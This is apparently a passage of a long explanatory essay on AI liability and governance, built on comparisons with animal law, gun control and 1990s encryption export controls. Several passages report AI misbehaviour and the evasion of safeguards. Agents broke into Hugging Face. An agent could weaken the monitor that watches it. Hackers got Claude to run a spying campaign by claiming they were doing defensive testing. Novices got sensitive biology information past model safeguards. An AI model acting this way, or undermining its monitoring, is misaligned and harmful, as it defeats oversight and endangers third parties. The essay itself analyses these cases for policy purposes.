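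The comparison with animals has attracted more attention lately. Farrar describes a framework by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which borrows from medieval English law on dogs, foxes and wolves. It sorts AI systems by how much risk they pose and whether a person or organisation can answer for them. In this scheme, New York City's business chatbot, which told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips, is a Pomeranian because it poses little risk and has a clear owner. A system that ranks emergency patients is a pit bull, which also has an owner but needs closer regulation. An open model that thousands of people have copied and altered is a fox. High-risk agents that nobody controls are wolves, which medieval England hunted down instead of regulating.

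There would be nobody to sue for damage done by a system in the wolf category, so the framework's practical use is in keeping systems out of it. Registration might help, as it does with dogs. For systems that have owners, English law offers two possible standards. Under the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, must pay for any damage it does. The keeper of a dog generally has to pay without proof of carelessness only if the damage came from a dangerous trait that the keeper knew about.

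Under the second standard, AI companies would be safer from liability if they never studied their agents' tendencies, or never published what they found. Anthropic and OpenAI have now published lists of such tendencies, which is the kind of knowledge that makes a dog's owner liable for the next bite. Treating powerful agents more like tigers would remove the advantage of not looking or not publishing, because companies would be liable whether they knew or not. They would also have to pay for some accidents that no reasonable care could have prevented, and small firms might not be able to insure against them.

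None of these models settles who the owner is when one company builds an agent and another uses it. The answer was easy in the 2026 incidents because the developers were mostly running their own models. In ordinary use, the customer sets the agent's goal and grants it access, while the developer has shaped its behavior and, if it hosts the model, can monitor the agent and shut it off. A sensible division would make the customer responsible for harm caused by the access it granted, and the developer responsible for harm caused by a tendency the customer could not have discovered. If the customer had downloaded and retrained the model, it would bear nearly all the responsibility.

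### Still a tool, on one view

The investor Marc Andreessen put the opposing case in a 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". He wrote that AI is mathematics and code, "owned by people, used by people, controlled by people", and that it does not want anything. The incidents of 2026 can be made to fit this description. In each, people had chosen to run the model, given it a task and left it some route to the outside world, and they could restrict its access afterwards. The description can also protect customers. Air Canada tried to present its chatbot as something other than the company's tool, and a customer would have lost money if the tribunal had agreed.

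The claim of control is the weak point, because the power to stop an agent is of little use until someone notices what it is doing. The break-in at Hugging Face surprised even the agents' developers. Weinstock expects agents to pass work on to thousands of other agents, which would leave no one able to reconstruct the chain of decisions. An agent that can change the software around it might also weaken the system that monitors it, and the company could then miss its chance to step in.

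Andreessen's view therefore works better as an answer to who should pay for harm than as a description of how agents behave. The law can treat an AI agent as the tool of whoever deploys it and still hold that person liable for harm they did not intend, just as it already holds tiger owners liable. It can also require companies to keep the control that Andreessen assumes they have, with logs the agent cannot alter, monitoring it cannot switch off, and a deadline for telling outsiders when the agent has entered their systems.

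## Firearms: lethality, makers' liability and gun files since 1968, and harmful uses of AI

American gun dealers must run a background check on every buyer, while British shops sell kitchen knives to adults without one. The usual explanation is that guns kill more easily, but criminologists in the 1960s disagreed about whether that mattered. Marvin Wolfgang, who had studied homicides in Philadelphia, wrote in 1958 that taking away the gun would have prevented few of the shootings, because the killers would have used another weapon.

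### Gun and knife attacks in Chicago

In 1968 the law professor Frank Zimring tested that claim in *Is Gun Control Likely To Reduce Violent Killings?*, using Chicago police records for 1965 to 1967. He reasoned that without guns most attackers would turn to knives, the next most common weapon in homicides, so he compared how often gun and knife attacks ended in death.

| Weapon | Attacks the victim survived | Deaths | Deaths per 100 attacks |
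|---|---|---|---|
| Knives | 16,127 | 391 | 2.4 |
| Guns | 5,583 | 777 | 12.2 |

A reported gun attack was about five times as likely to kill as a reported knife attack. Wolfgang's supporters could reply that the difference lies in the attackers, because people who really want to kill choose guns. To test this, Zimring examined 366 knife attacks and 247 gun attacks from four weeks in late 1967, using the location of the wound as a sign of intent. About 70% of the knife attacks had wounded the victim in the head, neck, back, chest or another vital area, compared with 56% of the gun attacks. Even when he compared all the gun attacks with only the knife attacks that had punctured a vital area, guns killed two and a half times as often.

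Other records suggested that many killers had no settled plan to kill. Police traced 82% of the 1967 homicides to quarrels and noted drinking in 54%, and 70% of those killed by gunfire had a single wound. Zimring thought a bar fight usually stops once somebody is down, so the loser's survival depends heavily on the winner's weapon. He declined to estimate how many lives a ban would save, writing that the data supported nothing more precise than "quite substantial".

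Later research mostly supports him. In 1972 Zimring found that attacks with larger-calibre guns killed more often than attacks with smaller ones. In 2018 Anthony Braga and Philip Cook found the same in Boston shootings, where the number and location of wounds did not vary with calibre. This is strong evidence that the weapon itself matters, since few attackers choose a calibre according to how much they want to kill. *Firearms and Violence* reports that American offenders used guns in 28% of serious violent crimes but in 71.5% of criminal homicides.

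Critics have disputed both Zimring's method and his conclusion. Reason (1977) cited two writers who rejected the method, and suggested that Americans may be worse with knives than people from places where the knife is the main weapon. GunCite, a site critical of gun control, presents a more serious objection to banning handguns alone. In a survey of about 2,000 prisoners, over 80% of those who had often misused handguns said they would switch to rifles or shotguns, which are deadlier. If 30% of handgun attackers did so, homicides might nearly double. But this objection applies only to that kind of ban, and it relies on what prisoners said they would do. Rifles are also hard to carry into places such as bars. Cook, quoted in The Dish's *Gun Control* (2008), considered it "patently absurd" to think that reducing the number of guns would be useless, because scarcity would raise their price for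 criminals too.

### The 1968 Act and the 2005 shield

Lee Harvey Oswald bought the rifle that killed President Kennedy by mail order, under a false name. Congress passed the Gun Control Act in October 1968, after the murders of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy that year. The act required gun dealers to hold a federal licence and record each buyer, and it ended most mail-order sales between states. It also barred several groups, including people with felony convictions, from having guns.

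For 25 years a buyer only had to sign a form saying that none of the bars applied. The Brady Act of 1993 required dealers to check buyers' records, and since 1998 most have done so through an FBI database that usually returns a result within minutes. Private sellers who are not in the business of selling guns don't have to run the federal check. The check looks for signs in a person's record that they will misuse a gun, which makes it better suited to preventing deliberate crime than a test of skill like the driving test.

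None of these rules sets a safety standard for the gun itself, and Congress barred the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the agency that oversees household goods, from setting one. Lawsuits were the other way to press manufacturers to change their designs and sales practices. Starting in 1998, New Orleans, Chicago and some thirty other cities and counties sued gun makers over the cost of shootings. Smith & Wesson agreed to changes in 2000, and many gun owners boycotted the company.

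Congress ended most of this litigation with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which bars civil suits against makers and sellers for harm that results from someone's criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun. The exceptions include suits over a defect that makes a gun fire by accident, a sale to someone the seller should have known was dangerous, or a knowing violation of a law on the sale or marketing of guns that led to the harm.

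Families of people killed in the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting used the exception for marketing laws to sue Remington, arguing that it had advertised its rifle in a way that broke Connecticut's unfair trade practices law. The state's highest court let the claim proceed in 2019, and Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022.

Mexico tried to use the same exception. In 2021 it sued seven American gun makers and a distributor, saying that they helped rogue dealers supply traffickers who armed the drug cartels. Mexico has very strict gun laws and only one gun shop, which the army runs. Its lawyers said that the makers knew which dealers were selling to traffickers, kept supplying those dealers without imposing any controls on them, and designed some guns to appeal to cartel members.

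In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers aided and abetted unlawful sales. She reasoned that the makers treated rogue dealers like any other dealers, and that failing to police a customer does not amount to joining in the customer's crime. The guns with Spanish names and military looks were legal products that many ordinary people buy. The Court reached a similar result for internet providers in the *Cox* copyright case nine months later.

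A company that releases an open-weight model is in roughly the same position as these gun makers were, several steps removed from a crime that it can foresee only in general terms. The maker of a hosted model deals with the user directly rather than through a dealer, sometimes while the user is committing the crime.

### When the gun became a file

Dealer licences work because somebody has to hand over a physical gun. In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a Texas law student and founder of the group Defense Distributed, posted plans for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told him to take them down, on the theory that posting the files where foreigners could reach them was an unlicensed export of weapons data.

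Wilson complied, but copies were already on file-sharing sites. In 2015 Defense Distributed sued, arguing that the files were speech, much as cryptographers had argued about their programs in the 1990s. An appeals court refused in 2016 to let it publish while the case went on. The Trump administration agreed in a 2018 settlement to allow publication, but a federal judge in Seattle blocked the agreement hours before the files were due online. Wilson began selling the files to customers inside the United States instead. In 2020 the government moved control of most gun exports to the Commerce Department, whose rules still require a licence to post ready-to-print gun files on the open internet.

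Seven years after the takedown order, anyone who wanted the plans could find them. But the dispute slowed the most visible publisher, and the government kept its authority over later ones. Meanwhile, regulators turned to the parts that people still had to buy. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a rule that treats some kits for home-made guns as firearms, so their sellers need a licence and must run background checks on buyers.

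Nobody can recall open model weights or gun files once they are released, and for enforcement this is the most important similarity between them. Weights are harder to control in another respect, because using them takes only a computer, which can be rented by the hour from a company with little reason to ask what it is for. A gun file is useless without a printer, some metal and ammunition, and a shopkeeper may notice an odd order. But an amateur can design a plastic pistol at home, while training a leading model takes a large company. The best chance to control either kind of file comes before its release, and for AI only a few companies can make that first release.

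### Good guys with models

Defenders of open models have used the gun comparison to argue for wide access. In *AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke*, which American Thinker published in September 2023 and ZeroHedge reposted, Dean argues that nuclear weapons are safest in a few rational hands because nobody can defend against them. Guns are safest when widely spread, in his view, because an armed citizen can stop a gunman. He thinks AI is like guns, so if a company or a prosecutor has a powerful model, ordinary people need one too. He wants governments to leave open models alone and non-profits to put more money into them.

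Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* makes the more familiar argument that bans fail. It opposes a campaign to license advanced AI and forbid superintelligence, citing 3D-printed guns as proof that controls on big producers cannot contain a technology for ever. It concedes that such controls might work for a while, since a data centre is about as hard to hide as a large illegal gun factory. It would rather keep AI away from dams, refineries and dangerous chemicals, and limit the resources a program can use. These rules restrict where a thing may go, as Britain's law on carrying knives does.

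People who want tighter control of AI also compare it to guns. Wroe (2026), in *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble*, also published by Open Forum as *Balance of terror*, asks readers to imagine giving all 8.3 billion people very big guns in the hope that the good ones would outshoot the bad. He thinks some in Silicon Valley propose roughly this for the most advanced models, even though those models are skilled at cyberattacks.

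Whether Dean or Wroe is right depends on whether defence keeps up with attack, and that varies with the harm. In computer security, a defender's model can find a flaw and help to repair it before anyone exploits it, so the case for wide access is stronger for AI than for guns, which cannot stop a bullet. A second chatbot gives little protection against a new disease, because vaccines take months to make and hospitals fill up in the meantime. Dean's argument from game theory also depends on opponents being rational and fearing retaliation, and an anonymous attacker has less to fear.

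*Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (Gans, 2026) models a market in which attackers, defenders and ordinary productive users all buy the same AI. A higher price makes both attackers and defenders spend less effort, and under the paper's assumptions attacks succeed just as often. If providers must compensate victims, victims have less reason to defend themselves and attackers earn more. Liability can still be worthwhile when it increases harm, provided the resources it saves outweigh both the harm and the loss to productive users driven away by higher prices. The result depends on the model, but it gives a reason to doubt that making a weapon more expensive always makes people safer.

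### The next most dangerous weapon

Zimring compared guns with the weapons attackers would probably have used instead. People now judge the marginal risk of AI in the same way. A model that explains something dangerous adds little risk if a library book explains it just as well. Researchers call the difference AI makes to a person's performance "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that safety researchers use the word mainly for gains that could create or increase risk, while others use it for any improvement.

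Researchers have measured uplift, the added ability to do harm that AI gives people, most carefully in biology, because the worst outcome there is a deliberate epidemic. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems in their own specialities. METR published an account, by one of the people behind it, of a trial that tested whether models with such scores help beginners at the laboratory bench.

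Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus in a laboratory. A random half could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The others could use the internet but not AI. The assessors did not know who was in which group.

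Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The people with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and got further through nearly every intermediate step. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

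Too few people finished for the trial to detect a moderate effect on completion. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that AI had doubled a completion rate of 6.6%. The trial is good evidence that the models of 2025 did not have a huge effect, but only weak evidence that they had no effect.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) left out the laboratory and got a very different answer. It gave 57 novices eight sets of written and computer-based biology problems, allowing some of them up to 13 hours for a task. Ten had no scientific background and worked both with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific training and mostly did one task under one condition. Answers were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it, with a range from 2.63 to 6.87. Experts had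 also taken four of the tests, using the internet but no AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information past the models' safeguards. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

| | Participants | Work | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Internet without AI | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
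| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Written and computer problems | Internet without AI | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |

These results may mean that laboratory work depends on a feel for the equipment that no text can supply, or that the models of 2025 gave beginners bad advice. To find out which, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat logs and notebooks from the laboratory trial. They concentrated on one task that began with choosing materials, a step that needs reading and computing but no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, and only 12 of them went on to succeed, which made the handwork look like the obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a workable combination. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, a respectable rate for beginners.

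They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. So the reassuring result of 2025 will not hold for long, though nobody knows whether those who chose wrongly would have succeeded in the lab. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the two trials and concludes that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work.

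A large gain in beginners' lab skills would not translate directly into attacks, because an attacker also needs money, materials, patience and the will to attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose a future repeat of the trial found that AI made success five times as likely. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Still, doubling a small chance of an epidemic could matter more than a fivefold increase in the chance of a milder harm.

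Developers have begun to compare new models with older ones instead of with the internet. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether Beam, its new model, gave novices more help than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, in writing a plan for a dangerous biological project. Participants with Beam scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The comparison is fair if people can already get Kimi K3. But it also lets each developer justify a release by pointing to the previous one, and a series of small increases can add up to far more help than a library book gives.

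### Hackers with an assistant

Evidence on cyberattacks comes mainly from AI developers reporting misuse by their own customers. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to write the ransom demands. That November it described a spying campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for only a few decisions in each operation. It attacked about thirty targets and got into a small number of them, and it sometimes made up passwords that did not work.

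OpenAI's October 2025 report was less alarming, saying that malicious users were adding AI to familiar methods to move faster and were not gaining new kinds of attack from its models. The two companies' accounts are compatible, because the spies already knew how to break into networks and AI let them do more of it. A gun, by contrast, mostly lets a weak or unskilled person do what otherwise takes strength.

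None of these reports has a control group, so they document what happened but not how much AI contributed. They also predate the models of 2026, whose hacking ability worried the US government enough that it built its review of new models around hacking.

### One bullet, one epidemic

The deadliest mass shooting in modern American history, in Las Vegas in 2017, killed 60 people. The gunman fired on a concert from a hotel room where he had more than a dozen rifles, and the attack ended when he stopped firing. Guns do most of their damage through many separate uses. Nearly 47,000 people died of gun injuries in the United States in 2023, more than half of them by suicide.

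Software and germs can keep spreading after someone releases them. The WannaCry program of 2017 spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Its makers did not need generative AI, so not all such risk comes from new models. But a tool that let more people launch such attacks would increase the worst harm a single act could cause, in a way that selling one more rifle does not. For ordinary misuse, such as one threatening letter, AI is far less dangerous than a gun.

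Buyer checks suit guns partly because a gun has one main function, so the dealer knows what can go wrong and a conviction for violence is relevant. A developer cannot list everything a model can do, and a criminal record reveals little about whether someone will misuse it for fraud, harassment or something worse. Checking everyone who wants help with a letter would burden a huge number of harmless people. Checks make more sense for particular abilities. A provider could require identification and a reason from anyone who wants unrestricted help with advanced virology or breaking into networks, and leave the rest of the service open. This would resemble the rules for machine guns, which Americans can own only after registration and closer vetting, more than the rules for pistols.

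### Suing the maker of a chatbot

American plaintiffs have started to treat chatbots as defective products. Garcia's suit against Character Technologies, an early example, was settled. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that the company had designed it badly and failed to warn of the danger. OpenAI denied responsibility and said, among other things, that he had misused the chatbot. Gun makers also used to argue in court that their customers had misused the product, before Congress shielded them from most such suits.

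These families have to show that a different design was possible and would have helped. That is often feasible for an image generator or a chatbot, because the provider could have refused a request or ended a conversation. It is harder when an AI system makes an obscure mistake. Abraham and Sharkey write in *Untangling AI Liability* that the difficulty of seeing inside AI systems has left some scholars without an answer and led others to piecemeal ones. They propose different approaches for different kinds of harm, and they see the critical question as whether the law of compensation can do this for what looks like a single subject.

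Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that the company was careless. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) recommends it as a way to move risk from society to the companies that seek the revenue. Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) sets out the usual case for strict liability but objects that companies pass on the cost of their liability insurance, so a steep rise in that cost could hurt the people the rule is supposed to protect.

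Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would choose the liability rule case by case, based on what kind of risk remains after reasonable care, who can reduce it and who can insure it. He rejects strict liability for AI that gives financial advice, because a market crash hits everyone at once and no insurer can spread the loss. By the same reasoning, companies could buy insurance for a delivery robot that bumps into people, but probably not for an AI-assisted epidemic, the harm that worries people most.

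Making producers pay for users' crimes also raises a question of fairness. One participant in a LessWrong discussion, *principles for product liability with application to ai*, asked whether it would mean that the attacks of 11 September 2001 should have bankrupted Boeing. Most people would say no, because the hijackers defeated security run by airlines and airports, and Boeing could not have stopped them. A company that hosts its own AI model controls much more than Boeing did, because it builds the model, runs the service and its security, and can monitor users.

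US senators have proposed both limiting and expanding AI developers' liability. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill to protect developers from suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, provided that the developers publish how their models work and where they fail. Later that year Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue their developers in federal court. The European Union has already adopted new rules on defective products that count software as a product and apply to anything that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. They exempt free and open-source software supplied non-commercially. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, proposes a similar exemption for fully open, non-commercial AI, but acknowledges that openness may increase misuse.

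### Whether lawsuits can replace rules

Some supporters of developer liability want it to be the only rule. Kessler (2026), in *The Real AI Fear*, a Wall Street Journal column, argues that liability makes companies safer far more effectively than regulation does. Germany approved systems from BMW and Mercedes that let drivers take their eyes off the road, and in 2026 both companies paused them, citing costs. Kessler is convinced that the real reason was the prospect of paying for crashes that had previously been the driver's fault. If he is right, liability is powerful, but in this case it led companies to pause systems that regulators had approved, without showing that the systems were unsafe.

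The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees that companies should be liable but denies that this is a reason to drop regulation. He cites aviation, which has both design standards and lawsuits. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Hawley asked him why Congress should not simply let people sue, since regulators tend to fall under the influence of the industries they oversee. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps, for example over copyright and mass-produced misinformation. According to Marcus, Hawley now supports both lawsuits and regulation.

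Marcus's point about delay is persuasive for fast-moving products but less so for long-recognized wrongs. A court can hear a claim about a dead child or a ruined business while a legislature is still drafting definitions. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) make this case in the title of their podcast interview, *Courts Can Address AI Harms Before Regulators Do*. Gabriel Weil, the law professor interviewed for The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, thinks liability may be the best tool for shaping developers' decisions. The Institute for Law & AI has defended state liability rules against a proposed federal moratorium, whose advocate feared that conflicting state rules would burden small developers.

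Liability deters a company only up to the value of the company. A firm that ten billion dollars in damages would bankrupt loses no more if the damages are a trillion, so the threat is weakest for the largest disasters. Weil has suggested extra damages in smaller cases that came close to catastrophe, which would make companies pay for risks while they still can. The idea is clever, but a jury would have to estimate the damages from a disaster that did not happen.

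Ramakrishnan (2026), in the Yale Journal on Regulation, goes further than Marcus and calls liability after the fact "in certain respects perverse" for the most advanced AI. Society depends largely on developers to discover the risks, but a company that expects to be sued over what it knew has a reason to know less. English law gives the keeper of a dog the same incentive. Ramakrishnan wants the government or neutral experts to make sure that developers investigate properly. A duty to investigate would work well alongside lawsuits, since companies could not benefit from staying ignorant.

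### A gun shield for AI

If Congress passed a version of the 2005 Act that covered AI models instead of guns, the widow of the man who died at Florida State University could probably not sue OpenAI, because the gunman's crime would be the legal cause of the death even if ChatGPT had helped him plan it. Victims of fraud or hacking would face the same bar. The Raines could probably still sue, because no crime was involved. A company could probably also sue if an AI agent broke into its network while pursuing a harmless goal, since there would be no criminal user to blame.

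The exception for sellers who should have known that a buyer was dangerous would matter more for AI than it does for guns. A gun dealer sees a customer for perhaps half an hour, while a company that hosts its model may have months of a user's conversations. If the user has described a planned attack, each further answer is something like another sale. Providers would argue about how closely they must read private messages, and a badly drafted exception could reward those that chose not to read any.

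The exception for breaches of marketing and sales laws would have less effect if the gun makers' shield were copied for AI. Gun makers and dealers are subject to many statutes that a plaintiff can cite, and Congress gave that existing regulation as one reason for the shield. AI developers in the United States face much less regulation, so a copy of the shield would protect them without the licences, records and buyer checks that preceded it for guns. A faithful copy would have to add substitutes, such as tests before release, identity checks for the most dangerous abilities, and a duty to report misuse.

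Under the reasoning of the *Sony* case, developers of open-weight models have a stronger claim to a conditional liability shield than hosted providers, which can refuse requests. The shield could depend on whether developers tested a model before releasing it.

A liability shield would also keep information from the public. The Sandy Hook families insisted on the right to publish Remington's internal documents as part of their settlement. Outsiders know about AI-assisted hacking mostly from what Anthropic and OpenAI choose to announce, and if judges had to dismiss lawsuits at the start, they would not order the companies to hand over more.

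## Encryption: export controls from the 1970s to 2000, and controls on AI models in 2025 and 2026

American export law once classed encryption software as a munition, alongside rifles and ammunition. For about twenty years, the government tried to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands by licensing exports. It gave up most of the effort in 2000. In 2025 and 2026 it applied export law to AI models, and critics accused it of repeating its mistake with encryption.

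### Codes outside the government

Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, dominated the study of codes in the United States. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) mentions a small commercial market, but the government kept the most advanced techniques secret.

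With older codes, sender and receiver used the same key, so they had to exchange it safely before they could exchange anything else. An embassy could use a courier, but a shop could not send one to every customer. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way round this, public-key cryptography. Each person has two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. A year later three researchers at MIT worked out a practical version, RSA. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. A computer can multiply the primes quickly, but if they are large enough, no known computer can recover them from the product in a useful time.

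The NSA worried that foreigners would adopt codes it could not break. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes how the agency tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding work on cryptography. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineers' institute that a conference on the subject could break arms export rules. He said he was writing as a private citizen, but the press reported that the NSA was harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings. The agency then began to discuss the problem in public for the first time. From 1979 it worked with academics, who came to accept that it had a legitimate interest in reviewing some research, within limits.

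Vermeer credits the policy's early success to this agreement, which broke down over the next two decades as banks, shops and hospitals began to need encryption and software companies became its main suppliers. The government still treated their products as munitions, and the companies felt they had no say in the rules.

### What a 40-bit key was worth

A key is a string of binary digits, or bits. An attacker who knows the method but not the key can try every possible string, and each extra bit doubles the number to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possibilities, so a machine that tries a million keys a second needs at most 13 days to find it, and on average half that. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities, so the same machine would need up to 2,300 years.

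The National Research Council reported that in the 1990s officials generally released products from the munitions rules if they used keys of 40 bits or fewer. American companies therefore often made two versions of the same program. Netscape, the leading web browser of the time, used 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for most other people.

| Key length | Possible keys | Longest search at a million keys a second | Longest search at 90 billion keys a second |
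|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 13 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,300 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁵ years | about 10²⁰ years |

The last column is roughly the speed of a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built in 1998 for less than $250,000. The machine found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message from the 40-bit Netscape browser in eight days, mostly using otherwise idle workstations.

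Limiting exported encryption to 40-bit keys let the NSA easily decrypt a lot of ordinary foreign traffic. Anyone else with a roomful of computers could do the same, including thieves who wanted the credit card numbers of American shops' foreign customers.

### PGP and the Clipper chip

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote a free program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, which put strong encryption on home computers. A friend posted it on the internet, and people abroad were soon using it. Federal investigators spent three years examining whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile MIT Press had published the program's source code, the text that programmers write and read, as a book. The government did not require a licence to export books, so anyone could mail a copy to Europe and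 type or scan the program back in, as volunteers did with a later version.

The government's other idea was key escrow, in which somebody besides the user holds a spare key. In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each keep half of the information needed to reconstruct the key, and police with legal authority could ask for both halves. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around this. Clipper phones sent a block of data that would let the police find the right key, and the receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a check. The check was only 16 bits long, so a computer could, in under an hour, find a fake block that passed. Callers could then use the encryption without letting the police find the key. Hardly anyone outside the government bought the phones in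 any case. Foreign companies had little reason to buy a phone whose keys the US government could reconstruct.

At Congress's request, a 16-member committee of the National Research Council studied encryption policy for two years. In 1996 it concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. According to Tech Monitor, the committee wanted the government to make 56-bit products easy to export, to raise that limit as computers improved, and not to push key escrow aggressively. It also feared that foreign companies would sell the products that American companies could not. Most members had seen classified information, but the committee decided that the public could debate the policy properly without it.

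At the end of 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department. Michael Aaron Cody, in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay for Foreign Policy In Focus, writes that it did this once officials saw that nobody could contain published mathematics. Officials' views seem to have changed more gradually than that, because Commerce still required licences for strong products, and for two years it offered easier terms for 56-bit exports to companies that promised to build in access for the police.

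### Code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining how it worked. The State Department told him he would need an arms exporter's licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that the First Amendment protected his source code as it protected his paper.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel agreed, finding in August 1997 that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on publication (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld her decision by two votes to one (*Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, 1999). The majority objected that the rules made scientists get a licence before publishing and gave officials almost unlimited discretion over whether to grant it. They limited the ruling to source code, rather than all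 software, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The dissenting judge considered source code mainly a tool for making a computer do something.

Their decision never became settled law. In September the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another federal appeals court, ruling in a similar suit by a law professor, also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left the government room to regulate what the code does. Officials formally kept the power to control intangible code, and the Supreme Court never ruled on how far that power went. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) therefore overstates the outcome when it says the suits of the 1990s settled that officials can control such code.

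In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies sell consumer encryption of any key length to most countries after a single technical review. People could post source code online if they notified the government. By then Congress was considering bills to end the controls, foreign companies were selling strong products, and a machine built in 1998 had shown that encryption at the 56-bit limit could be broken in days.

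### Flaws that outlived the rules

Programs that had to connect to both American and foreign computers included weak "export-grade" encryption alongside the strong kind. Nobody had a pressing reason to remove the weak option after 2000, and in 2015 researchers found two ways to exploit it.

The first flaw, FREAK, involved the old rules' 512-bit limit on exported RSA keys. (RSA keys have to be much longer than the keys in the table above, because an attacker can look for the two primes instead of trying every string.) Someone who could intercept a connection could make the browser and the website use the export option, even though both supported strong keys, and then break the weak one. Breaking it took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. More than a quarter of secure web servers were vulnerable, including the one for the NSA's public website.

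Logjam was a similar attack on the key-exchange method that Diffie and Hellman had invented. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of preliminary calculation on that prime, the researchers could break individual connections to roughly 7% of the million most popular websites in about a minute each.

Vermeer adds that the same practice was partly responsible for vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard that police and other emergency services use in many countries. One TETRA cipher had an 80-bit key, but its design reduced its effective strength to 32 bits. An attacker testing a million keys a second could try every remaining key in about 72 minutes.

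Vermeer calls this history a "cautionary tale". The controls probably slowed the global spread of strong encryption, but determined users, who worried the government most, got it anyway. The controls also seem to have cost American software companies sales, though nobody can measure the loss. They weakened security at home as well as abroad and left a lasting distrust of the NSA, which later attempts to put backdoors into encryption standards made worse. Vermeer therefore urges caution in applying the encryption model to AI. He thinks nuclear-style controls might suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he prefers the example of genetic engineering, where scientists paused risky experiments in the 1970s until they had agreed on rules.

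### Model weights in the export rules

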